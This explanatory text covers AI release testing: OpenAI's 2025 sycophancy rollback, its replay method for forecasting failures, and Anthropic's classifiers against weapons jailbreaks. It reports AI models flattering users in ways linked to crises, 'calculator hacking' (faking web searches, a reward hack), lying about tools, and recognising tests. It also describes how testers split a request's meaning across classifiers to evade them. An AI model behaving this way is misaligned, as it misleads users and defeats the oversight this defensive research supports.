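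An *A/B test* gives a new version to a small group of users and compares their behaviour with that of users on the old version. OpenAI looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the new version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. If people like flattery, the fault shows up as an improvement on these measures, and a larger test would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion. OpenAI had also used the clicks to help train the model, so they were not an independent check on it.

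Only the remaining check raised a warning. Before each launch, experienced staff talk to the new model in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks". This time, some of them felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI says that the testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and keep them talking. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If this account is right, OpenAI had identified the fault before it released the model.

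OpenAI says it released the update because the users who tried the model liked it, and calls this the wrong decision. The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) thinks the biggest mistake was to let automated tests and A/B results overrule the testers' vibe checks. That seems right in this case, but it is harder to apply as a general rule, because testers may also feel uneasy about versions that turn out to be fine. Without a record of how often their unease is justified, a manager has little basis for weighing it against a favourable A/B test. A sycophancy score would have given both the testers and those who favoured release evidence they could check.

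### Five days in April

OpenAI gives dates but few clock times, so the lengths below are approximate.

| Stage | What happened | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Detection and triage | The rollout began on Thursday, April 24. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI was sure that something was wrong. | About 3 days |
| Mitigation | Engineers changed the system prompt late on Sunday night. | Hours |
| Rollback | OpenAI began restoring an older version on Monday, April 28. | About 24 hours |

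OpenAI took longer to recognise the problem than to complete any other stage, although users complained as soon as they had the update. VentureBeat names Emmett Shear, who had briefly been OpenAI's chief executive, among them. OpenAI spent the two days after the rollout monitoring early use and feedback. Its account doesn't show when staff first took the complaints seriously, so it's unclear how much of the delay was spent noticing the failure and how much was spent judging how serious it was.

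Live scanning did not help because nobody had set it up to look for this kind of fault. At the time, OpenAI's investigations team searched for problems such as fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

Flattery would have been much easier to measure than the pharmacy's rare dosing errors. If the share of flattering answers rose from 10% to 20%, random samples of 500 answers from each version would contain about 50 and 100 flattering answers, a difference too large to attribute to chance. An imperfect grader could still detect such a rise if it judged both versions the same way. OpenAI could have run this comparison during the A/B test, before most users received the update.

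The prompt edit was faster because it changed only text, while a rollback replaces the model for hundreds of millions of people. OpenAI says the rollback took about a day to complete without making the service unstable or causing new problems. On April 29, chief executive Sam Altman wrote that free users were back on the earlier version and paying users would hopefully follow later that day, as Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* reports.

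The edit was also a weaker remedy. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report for a later model, notes that system prompts are easy to change but affect answers less than further training does. OpenAI says in its post-mortem that the edit removed much of the harm, but gives no measurement.

### The version OpenAI restored

The rollback returned users to a late-March version, known internally as GG, which was also sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries quote a post in which Altman said that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying". OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have lost gains in maths, science and coding.

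Signs of trouble had appeared in March, when Altman and other leaders received emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. The newspaper later found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. HH was in general use for only about five days, so the cases are better evidence of a longer-running problem than of harm from that one update.

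The correction time therefore depends on what counts as the failure. The sharp increase in flattery lasted about five days, but the broader fault lasted more than four months, at least from late March until August 7, when OpenAI released GPT-5.

To train GPT-5, OpenAI graded answers to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the grades as a reward signal. In an offline test where lower scores are better, the most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's faster model 0.052 and its slower reasoning model 0.040. In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers were less common from the faster model than from GPT-4o, by 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones. These results compare GPT-5 with the GPT-4o that remained after the rollback, so they show how much that version could still improve.

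Scores can also improve because a model has learned which answers the grader scores highly. The GPT-5 card does not specify whether the tests and training used the same grader. In *GPT-5s Are Alive*, the blogger thezvi agreed that sycophancy had changed but thought it "still isn't great".

Silberling (2026), in *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model*, reports that OpenAI had meant to retire GPT-4o in August 2025 but kept it available to some ChatGPT users until February 2026. When OpenAI withdrew it, it was still the company's highest-scoring model for sycophancy.

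### What became of the promised tests

In its post-mortem, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also said it would treat hallucination, deception, poor reliability and personality faults as grounds for blocking a launch. Proxy measurements or testers' impressions could justify blocking a launch even when A/B results looked good. The company planned to let volunteers try some models before release and to list known limitations in its notes on even small updates.

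The GPT-5 system card included a sycophancy score, but five later cards do not report one in their safety sections. The first of these is OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (November 2025). OpenAI may still run the test privately, but outsiders can't tell whether a new model flatters people more than the last one did.

Those cards do report on *emotional reliance*, or unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT. In October 2025, OpenAI introduced tests for it and for responses to possible delusions, psychosis or mania, as part of work with more than 170 mental health experts. These tests address some of the most serious harms that sycophancy can contribute to, but they can't replace a sycophancy test, because an assistant can praise a hopeless business plan without encouraging attachment. Willison also complained that the GPT-5.1 addendum gives very little detail about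 what its benchmarks test.

OpenAI has since made the tests harder. The *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) introduced long conversations with simulated users. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for an August update, compares several models on these deliberately difficult conversations. For emotional reliance, the share of acceptable answers fell from 98.7% for GPT-5.3 Instant to 96.5% for GPT-5.5 Instant, a drop that the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) describes as not statistically significant. The share rose to 98.9% after a June update and fell to 96.1% for the new GPT-5.6 Sol. In September, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported an improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol.

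A worse score does not automatically block a launch. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 even though it did slightly worse than the October version of GPT-5 in offline tests of emotional reliance. The August version of GPT-5.6 Sol also did significantly worse on self-harm than the model it replaced, with acceptable answers falling from 96.7% to 90.1%. OpenAI released it after live experiments showed no increase in undesired answers, and said it would investigate the discrepancy between the test and live results.

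Favourable results from live users outweighed a warning from another source, as they had in April 2025. The live results are more relevant now because they count bad answers as well as what users like, but small experiments are poor at detecting rare failures. Suppose the old version gives one bad answer in 10,000 and the new version is 50% worse. If each gives 100,000 answers, the old version would produce about 10 bad ones and the new version about 15. But if the two versions were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in that direction, about one time in six. OpenAI acknowledges that such measurements have wide error bars. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes how the company now also replays past conversations with a new model to forecast some kinds of failure.

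None of these later cards reports another rollback for flattery, but without a published score, outsiders would struggle to detect a smaller relapse. The commercial pressure remains. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

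## OpenAI's comparison of adversarial prompts with replayed conversations

A regression suite can show that an old failure has returned, but not how many users will run into it. OpenAI now tries to forecast that number before a release by replaying past ChatGPT conversations with the new model and counting the bad answers, a method it calls *deployment simulation*. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compares these forecasts with what happened after release.

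Williams and colleagues compared their method with *Challenging Prompts*, a test set that OpenAI uses for the safety scores in its system cards. It consists of real users' prompts that made earlier models misbehave, so it closely resembles a regression suite. Like other sets of hard cases, it does not measure failure rates in ordinary use, as OpenAI acknowledges in its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). But a reader who sees the hate speech score get worse from one version to the next is still likely to expect more hate speech from the new version. The researchers checked how often such inferences are right. They work for OpenAI, so both methods belong to their employer.

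### How a replay works

Suppose a user exchanged ten messages with GPT-5.2 in January. The researchers pick one of the user's messages at random, keep the conversation up to and including that message (the *prefix*), and discard the rest, including GPT-5.2's answer. Software removes account details and other identifying information. The candidate model, say GPT-5.4, then writes a new answer to that message.

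The researchers replay a large random sample of conversations. An automated audit searches the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet, and the team adds any important ones to its list. For each kind on the list, the team writes instructions for a grader, freezes them, and counts the answers the grader flags. If the grader flags 20 of 100,000 answers for harassment, the team forecasts the same rate in live use, because the sample has roughly the same mix of ordinary and awkward requests as the traffic it came from.

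After the release, the team runs the same graders on the new model's live answers and compares the live rate with the forecast. This comparison can't reveal errors in the graders. If a grader wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, it adds about 10 per 100,000 to both rates, so they could agree closely even if the true rate were only 5 per 100,000.

Each replay covers a single answer, and the user never reacts to it. Replays could therefore miss a fault that builds up over several of the new model's answers, although longer simulations did not noticeably improve the estimates in early experiments.

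### What the study covered

The data came from about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations between August 2025 and March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All four are "Thinking" models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. The graders, which were copies of GPT-5 Thinking, checked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involve unsafe content, such as hate, help with violent crime or encouragement of emotional reliance. Most of the other nine involve misleading the user, for example by inventing search results.

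Sycophancy is not on the list. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the method could be applied to any property of a model in use, so a replay graded for flattery might have revealed the April 2025 update's sycophancy before release.

The sample leaves out users who do not let OpenAI improve its models with their data, business customers, Temporary Chats and conversations with attached files. People with something to hide may well prefer Temporary Chats, in which case the true rates of some kinds of misuse are higher than the study's.

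Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were blind, meaning the researchers fixed them before looking at the live results. They reconstructed the GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 forecasts afterward. For comparison, they used Challenging Prompts, which cover nine of the eleven content categories, and a much simpler method, which covers all 20 categories and assumes that each failure will be as common with the new model as with the last one.

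### Up or down

Knowing whether a failure will become more or less common helps with a release decision. Four of the study's cases show how the methods' results can agree or differ. Live and replay rates are per 100,000 answers, and the last column is the share of Challenging Prompts that produced an unsafe answer.

| Failure and release | Live rate | Replay | Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
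| Hate, GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | 38.0 to 17.8 | 37.9 to 27.6 | 15.9% to 2.1% |
| Violent wrongdoing, GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | 35.2 to 19.7 | 26.1 to 14.3 | 1.8% to 4.1% |
| Extremism, GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | 0.8 to 4.6 | 0.8 to 1.3 | 0% to 0% |
| Sexual content, GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | 53.0 to 88.7 | 56.2 to 37.8 | 6.6% to 3.9% |

In 13 cases covered by both methods, the live rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay got the direction right in 12 (92%) and Challenging Prompts in seven (54%). Across all categories, including those Challenging Prompts do not cover, replay got the direction right for 84% of changes that large.

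In the violent wrongdoing row, GPT-5.1 did worse than GPT-5 on the difficult prompts but better in live use, which shows why a set of hard cases can mislead. Perhaps GPT-5.1 was easier to persuade with elaborate requests but better at refusing plain ones, which probably make up most of the traffic.

Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts are in the extremism category, where none of the models failed a single prompt. The score stayed at 0% across every release, so it indicated no direction of change, and the researchers counted that as a miss. Without extremism, replay is right in nine cases out of ten and Challenging Prompts in seven, which is a much weaker result for replay. A regression test that every version passes can't show whether a fault is becoming more common in live use.

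Neither method predicted the direction of small changes well. In the 14 cases where the live rate changed by less than a factor of 1.5, replay predicted the direction correctly in eight and Challenging Prompts in nine, while random guessing would average seven.

### How often

Forecasting the rate itself is harder. Across 60 combinations of category and release, forecasts from replay had a correlation of 0.91 with live rates on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so for a failure with a live rate of 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15.

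Those figures are less impressive than they look, because some failures are always much more common than others and any forecast that starts from past rates will get that right. The rates Williams and colleagues publish for GPT-5.4 give a correlation of about 0.88 for replay and 0.87 for assuming nothing has changed, with a median error of about 1.5-fold for both.

The study's formal test points the same way. It scores a forecast by how improbable the forecast makes the observed result. If the forecast rate is *p* and the grader flags *K* of *N* live answers, the score is

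−[*K* ln *p* + (*N* − *K*) ln(1 − *p*)] / *N*,

and lower is better. Replay scored better than the unchanged rates in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (*p* = 0.66). In other words, if chance alone decided which method did better in each category, replay would do at least this well about two times in three.

A few common failures dominate that average. The rates below are per 100,000 answers.

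| Failure | GPT-5.2, live | GPT-5.4, replay forecast | GPT-5.4, live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Replay clearly succeeded on lying about tools, where it forecast a threefold rise almost exactly. Fabricated facts worsened its average score the most, because its forecast there was too low by a factor of 2.5. That loss was about 70 times as large as the gain from being closer on extremism, a much rarer failure. Williams and colleagues say they care more about errors measured as ratios, which would treat rare and common failures alike. But they chose the scoring rule in advance, and replay shows no clear advantage on the median ratio either.

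They also point out that replay was more accurate than assuming no change in eight of the 11 categories where the live rate moved by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. The first figure makes replay look better than it is, because an assumption of no change is bound to be wrong wherever the rate changed a lot. Nobody knows before a release which categories those will be.

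The emotional reliance row is the most worrying for OpenAI. The live rate rose 2.5-fold, although replay had forecast a slight fall. OpenAI's other test of this failure, which uses simulated users in long conversations, had also shown GPT-5.4 doing better than earlier models. A change in who was using ChatGPT, or what they used it for, could explain part of the rise, but neither test predicted an increase.

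Replay gave better forecasts than Challenging Prompts in six of nine categories (*p* = 0.047). To forecast rates from Challenging Prompts, the researchers fitted a line for each category through the scores and live rates of the three earlier models, on logarithmic scales. Three points are little data for fitting a line. GPT-5.4 failed none of the prompts about non-violent wrongdoing, which produced a forecast of 0.7 per 100,000, but the live rate was 11.4. OpenAI never meant the scores to represent ordinary traffic, so it is not surprising that they forecast live rates poorly.

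The history of the forecasts is another reason for caution. The researchers registered their first set on March 6, 2026, and it did not significantly beat either baseline. After the release, but before seeing the live results, they improved the simulation and registered a second set, which significantly beat Challenging Prompts (*p* = 0.006). They later found an error in the Challenging Prompts estimates, and correcting it strengthened that baseline. They also found that they had entered GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which had made replay look better against the unchanged rates. The published figures correct both errors. Because they made these corrections after seeing the results, Williams and colleagues do not treat the win over Challenging Prompts as confirmed.

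### Calculator hacking

OpenAI uses the term *calculator hacking* for a behavior that first appeared in GPT-5.1. The model used its web browsing tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched for something. This is a form of *reward hacking*, in which a model learns to do what earns a high score in training instead of what its developers wanted.

Calculator hacking is also the best evidence that replay can find faults nobody has thought of. An adversarial prompt for it could hardly have existed before GPT-5.1's release, but the researchers' audit detected it in a simulated release of the model, so the audit would have given warning before the real one. The old conversations didn't need to contain an example, because the new model produced the behaviour itself when it answered them.

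This was the only significant new kind of misalignment the researchers knew of in the ChatGPT traffic they studied, so the audit's track record consists of one fairly common fault. For GPT-5.4, they audited about 700,000 live conversations and found nothing new. They calculate that they would have caught any fault more frequent than about 3 per 100,000, but this depends on the untested assumption that the audit notices every fault that occurs at least ten times.

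Calculator hacking was also the behavior that replay forecast least accurately. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 per 100,000, but the live rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. The forecast suggested that calculator hacking was becoming much less common, when it had become three times as common as with GPT-5.2.

### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because users ask the new model for different things, or because the simulation differs from the live service. To separate the two, the researchers later replayed GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own time in use. Let *F* be the original forecast, *S* the rate in this second replay and *L* the live rate. Then

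*F*/*L* = (*F*/*S*) × (*S*/*L*).

The first factor on the right reflects the change in conversations, and the second reflects the difference between the simulated and real environments. If *F* is 10, *S* is 12 and *L* is 24, the forecast is too low by a factor of 2.4, which is 1.2 from the conversations times 2 from the environment. The factors can also partly cancel, so a forecast may be accurate despite two errors.

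The environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect simulation, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5-fold. Williams and colleagues mainly suspect that their software for generating answers differed from the live service's, and say they have since fixed this.

Tools pose a more lasting problem, because a replay can't let an unreleased model send real emails or change real files, yet the model's behaviour may depend on what its tools return. OpenAI therefore has a second model simulate the tools' responses. In a trial with about 120,000 coding sessions by its employees, a judge saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and had to pick out the real one. At first the judge mistook the simulated version for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing,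 once the second model could consult the original session, a copy of the code, a database of past tool responses and read-only network services. The pharmacy would need similar simulated tools if its assistant could issue refunds.

A developer can also estimate the environment error before a release by replaying the current model on its own conversations. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI did this with GPT-5.5 and found a median error of 1.2-fold for forbidden content and 1.5-fold for misaligned behaviour. It then compared replays of the new and old models to cancel any bias common to both. The main warning was a 40% rise in forbidden sexual content, from 0.05% to 0.07% of answers, which OpenAI judged acceptable. The replay contained no calculator hacking, but given what happened with GPT-5.4, that is only mildly reassuring until live figures confirm it.

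OpenAI has not always been able to check its forecasts against live rates. *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) described the forecasting method as experimental, and OpenAI later changed it so much that a fair comparison for GPT-5.5 was no longer possible.

Traffic shifts from week to week, which would affect even a perfect simulation. In a typical category, the live rate varied more while a single model was in service than it did between successive models, though system prompt edits may account for some of this. The researchers drew their conversations from several weeks and now think the most recent ones might have worked better.

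### Whether the model can tell it is a test

A model shows *evaluation awareness* when it recognises that it is being tested. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could pass the tests required for release and then misbehave with users.

Williams and colleagues asked separate copies of GPT-5.2 to label conversations as real use or a test. The copies labelled 5.4% of live conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests. For six groups of conventional tests, covering coding, mathematics and misaligned behaviour, the figure was between 98.9% and 100%. These tests were recognisable mostly by their format, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called "solution.py". Many of the live conversations mislabelled as tests involved people trying out the model or getting help with homework.

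The researchers also searched the model's written reasoning for *metagaming*, or thoughts about how someone will grade or monitor it. It appeared in 0.12% of live conversations and 62% to 76% of the tests for misaligned behaviour. The rate in replayed conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the live rate.

However, Challenging Prompts were not among the tests in this comparison. They also come from real conversations, which OpenAI says is why many of its own tests avoid the problem. Evaluation awareness therefore probably doesn't explain why replay did better than Challenging Prompts. For a regression suite, the lesson is only that a customer's actual conversation is likely to make a more natural test than a prompt an engineer made up.

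Replay may also lose some of this advantage as models improve. When OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the model's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of them. The figure was 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks and 0.76% in the original sessions, which came from several models. Astra also had about half as many serious violations as Sol. Awareness doesn't seem to be the reason, because the gap was just as wide in tasks where neither model mentioned a test, although a model can recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

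### A version for outside researchers

Outsiders can't replay private ChatGPT conversations, so the researchers tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. WildChat users got free access to older OpenAI models in exchange for agreeing to share their chats. The researchers sampled 100,000 conversations and had newer models rewrite the final answer in each.

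Forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data. For a given kind of failure, the WildChat forecasts identified the better of two models 64% of the time, modestly better than chance. Graders who couldn't see the model's reasoning, as outsiders usually can't, were somewhat worse at detecting misaligned behaviour, though the difference was not statistically significant.

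Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the test to five models in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* GPT-5.1's calculator hacking appeared in replayed WildChat conversations at about the rate seen in live use, even though the conversations were two years older than the model. Prediction errors were about 37 times as large for six kinds of failure linked to tools and long tasks as for the rest. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations contain at most two user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting, so they offer few chances for such failures.

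Sheahan and Carroll also gave 10,000 of the prompts to 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge the answers. Eleven of the models also appeared in published results from Petri, Anthropic's automated tool for provoking serious misbehaviour, and their ranking was almost identical in both tests. Sheahan and Carroll are unsure whether this means that WildChat may reveal something about serious risks or that Petri's scores may depend largely on ordinary faults such as overconfidence. They also acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models.

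A company with its own logs can use those instead of WildChat. Before the pharmacy switches to a new rented model, it could replay last week's conversations through both the old and new models and compare the results, if its privacy terms allow.

### Choosing between them

The pharmacy's dosing fault affected one conversation in 10,000, so the team would have to replay about 30,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The dose test in its suite failed one time in five, so it needed only 14 runs for the same chance. At Bhardwaj's price of 3 cents a run, replay would cost about $900 and the test 42 cents. But the test exists only because somebody thought to ask about doses, and its 20% failure rate doesn't measure how many customers are at risk. Replay can measure that, and it can also find faults the suite doesn't cover.

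Replay soon becomes impractical as failures get rarer. OpenAI says its method can't measure anything less common than one in 200,000 messages. A service that gives a billion answers could therefore give up to 5,000 bad ones of a given kind that a replay wouldn't reliably detect. That may be tolerable for rude remarks, but for a failure such as help with a weapon, the developer has to search with adversarial prompts.

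Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily, then correcting the failure rate for the oversampling. If 1% of the pharmacy's conversations mention a dose, the team could replay 10,000 of those and multiply the failure rate by 0.01. The dosing fault would affect about 1% of that group, so the replay should contain around 100 examples, compared with one in a plain sample of the same size. This works only for dangers the team can already name, and the team can't learn from old conversations what users will try once a new model gives them new abilities.

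## Anthropic's live classifiers for weapons-related conversations

Detailed help with a chemical or biological weapon is too rare to measure by replaying conversations, and a single instance could be disastrous before the fault is fixed. Anthropic therefore tries to stop such answers while the model is still writing them. Its *Constitutional Classifiers* are policy scanners that check conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and they cut off an answer when its score gets too high. The company published one design in January 2025 and another that needs far less compute in January 2026.

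Both designs mainly target the *universal jailbreak*, a way of writing adversarial prompts that works on most questions in a dangerous subject. Anthropic reasons that a jailbreak that works only occasionally is of limited use for making a weapon, because the process takes many steps. A person without training needs detailed, correct answers about nearly all of them and can't tell when an answer is wrong.

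### From a written list to a classifier

In *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), the constitution is a plain-language list of content to block and content to allow. For chemical weapons, for example, it forbids content on purifying restricted chemicals but allows explanations of high-school chemistry and lists of common medications. The allowed list is meant to limit over-refusal, since without it the classifiers would have little information about where the boundary lies.

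Anthropic uses a language model to turn the list into training data. This model hasn't had the usual training to refuse, since it has to produce harmful examples. It writes questions for every category and then both harmful and harmless answers, and another model filters out accidental refusals. To add variety, Anthropic translates and paraphrases the examples, changes the system prompt and applies known types of adversarial prompt. A model also invents new adversarial prompts, including some that run over several messages. Anthropic then mixes in large pools of harmless text collected from contractors, not customers.

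The team then *fine-tunes* language models on this data, which means training them further for this one task. Its first classifiers were general models that were given the written rules and asked for a verdict. Fine-tuned classifiers can need much less computing power to run, and when testers find a weakness, the team can add examples of it to the data. To cover a new danger, the team edits the list, generates new examples and retrains the models.

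The 2025 design has two classifiers. The input classifier reads the user's message. The output classifier reads only the answer, and after every token it estimates the probability that the whole answer will turn out to be harmful. If *z*ₜ is its raw score after token *t*, the function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts that score into a probability. Sharma and colleagues got better results by training the classifier on its highest estimate so far:

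*p*ₜ = max(σ(*z*₁), …, σ(*z*ₜ)).

This matches live use, where an answer that has crossed the threshold once stays stopped, however harmless the next words would have been.

### What the first design cost

Sharma and colleagues tested two versions of this design. To test the first, they invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak and offered up to $15,000 for one. The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. Nobody got the model to answer all ten test questions with even half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. However, this version refused far more requests than later ones did.

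The second version used smaller classifiers and a new constitution for chemical weapons. It raised the refusal rate on live traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or 3,800 more refusals per million requests, and increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. The evidence for its robustness comes from automated tests, in which the model refused more than 95% of adversarial prompts held out from training, compared with 14% without the classifiers. This evidence is weaker than that for the first version, which required too much compute to use, because stored prompts can't adapt to a defence as a person can.

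### Judging the answer together with the question

Further testing showed that the pair of classifiers had a blind spot, which *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) traced to checking the two sides of a conversation separately. If the pharmacy's assistant answers "Two tablets every four hours", that is good advice for one medicine and dangerous for another, and a scanner that checks only the answer can't identify which medicine the customer asked about. A scanner that checks only the question can also miss a problem, because a vague request may look innocent until the answer shows how the model interpreted it. Testers found ways to hide the meaning of a request from one classifier and the meaning of the answer from the other.

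Hiding the meaning also makes the model less useful to an attacker. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, but scored 49% and 32.3% under two methods of disguise. The gap between those two scores worries Cunningham and colleagues because it suggests that attackers could find a disguise that reduces performance less.

Anthropic's remedy is an *exchange classifier*. It first reads the question alone, then checks the question and answer together as each new batch of tokens arrives. The existing input classifier did this well without special training. But it is a larger model than the old output classifier and now has to read every answer, so the system needed 50% more computing power than the two-classifier design.

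### Two stages

Most conversations have nothing to do with weapons, so the team put a classifier that uses less compute in front of the more compute-intensive one. The first classifier checks everything and passes about 10% of the traffic to the second. A false alarm at the first stage leads to a second check rather than a refusal, so the team can set the threshold low enough to catch nearly every attack in its test data.

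The first-stage classifier takes about a third as much compute per exchange as the second-stage classifier. If the second-stage classifier uses 1 unit per exchange, the first stage uses 0.33 units and the second stage, which runs on 10% of exchanges, adds an average of 0.10. The first stage therefore accounts for 77% of the 0.43 total. With newer models and faster software as well, the system used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier. Any further large saving had to come from the first stage.

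### A probe on the model's own activations

For the 2026 system, the team replaced the cheap classifier with something that costs almost nothing. When a language model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called *activations*, which the model uses to work out what comes next. A *linear probe* multiplies each of these numbers by a learned weight and adds up the results:

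*z*ₜ = *v* · *x*ₜ + *b*.

Here *x*ₜ is the list of activations at token *t*, *v* is the list of weights and *b* is a constant. The function σ again converts the score into a probability. The model has already computed the activations to write its answer, so the probe only has to do the final sum. Cunningham and colleagues count the arithmetic operations needed for Gemma 3 27B, a freely downloadable model from Google. A probe on all its layers needs about 377,000 per token, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

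A probe this simple can overreact to single words, so the team averages its scores over the last *M* tokens:

*z̄*ₜ = (*z*ₜ + *z*ₜ₋₁ + … + *z*ₜ₋*ₘ*₊₁) / *M*.

An *M* of about 16 gave the best results. Suppose one alarming token scores 8 and the fifteen before it score −4 each. Alone, the alarming token would give a probability of harm above 99.9%. The average score is −3.25, which gives about 4%, so the answer continues. If the following tokens also score 8, the average soon turns positive. The live system uses a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because this requires storing only one number.

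The second problem is that each training example has one label for the whole exchange. Two conversations might open with the same chemistry lesson before one of them turns to weapons. Ordinary training counts every token equally, so the "harmful" label pulls the probe's estimate up during the lesson and the "harmless" label pulls it down. The probe ends up giving an innocent passage about a 50% chance of being harmful.

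The team's solution is to give more weight to the tokens that the probe scores highest:

*L* = Σ *w*ₜ ℓ(*y*, σ(*z̄*ₜ)), with *w*ₜ = exp(*z̄*ₜ/τ) / Σ exp(*z̄*ₛ/τ).

The label *y* is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one. Both sums run over the tokens of the exchange. The penalty ℓ (cross-entropy) is −ln *p* for a harmful exchange and −ln(1 − *p*) for a harmless one, where *p* is the probe's probability of harm. The constant τ controls how strongly the weights, known as softmax weights, favour high scores, and the team set it to 1.

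In a harmful exchange with just two scored positions, a classifier might score −4 during the lesson and 3 once the exchange turns to weapons. With equal weights, the loss is about 2.03, nearly all of it a penalty for correctly treating the lesson as innocent. With softmax weights, the lesson gets less than 0.1% of the weight and the loss falls to about 0.05. For a harmless exchange with the same scores, switching to softmax weights raises the loss from about 1.5 to 3. This higher penalty suits a live scanner, because one confident false alarm is enough to end an answer.

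The team tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges by human testers whose work was not in its training data. A probe that used every layer missed about 1.4% of the attacks, and probes that used fewer layers missed more. The probe did better than the cheap classifier and almost as well as the expensive one, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests.

### How the probe and the classifier share a decision

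In the finished system, the probe watches every exchange with Claude Sonnet 4.5. If its score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to an exchange classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. The decision then depends on both:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

For example, if the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −3, the final score is −0.25, which cancels the probe's alarm. Of every 100,000 exchanges in live traffic, about 5,500 go to the second stage and 50 end in a refusal, so more than 99% of the probe's alarms have no effect on the user.

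Including the probe's score in the final decision helps because the probe and the classifier make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores agreed less closely with the Haiku classifier's than the two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. Together, the probe and the Haiku classifier let through fewer of the stored attacks than either did alone. The researchers chose the best mixture of the two scores using the same attacks on which they reported the result, which slightly overstates the benefit, but an equal mixture did almost as well.

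The second stage can't block an exchange that the probe doesn't pass on. If the probe passed on 99% of harmful exchanges and the second stage blocked 95% of those, the system would block about 94% of harmful exchanges, no matter how well the second stage could classify the 1% it never receives.

The first stage now uses almost no compute and the second handles 5.5% of the traffic, so the total is about 0.055 units, compared with 0.43 before. This matches the eightfold reduction Cunningham and colleagues report.

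### Four systems compared

The paper compares the two-classifier design with its three successors. Computing use is relative to the two-classifier design. A serious vulnerability is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, with each answer earning at least half the marks of one from a model without safeguards.

| System | Computing cost | Serious vulnerabilities | Rate per 1,000 attempts | Share of live traffic refused |
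|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The latest system clearly uses far less compute than the first one in the table. If the first added about as much to the compute needed to run a model as the published 2025 version did (23.7%), the latest would add a little under 1%.

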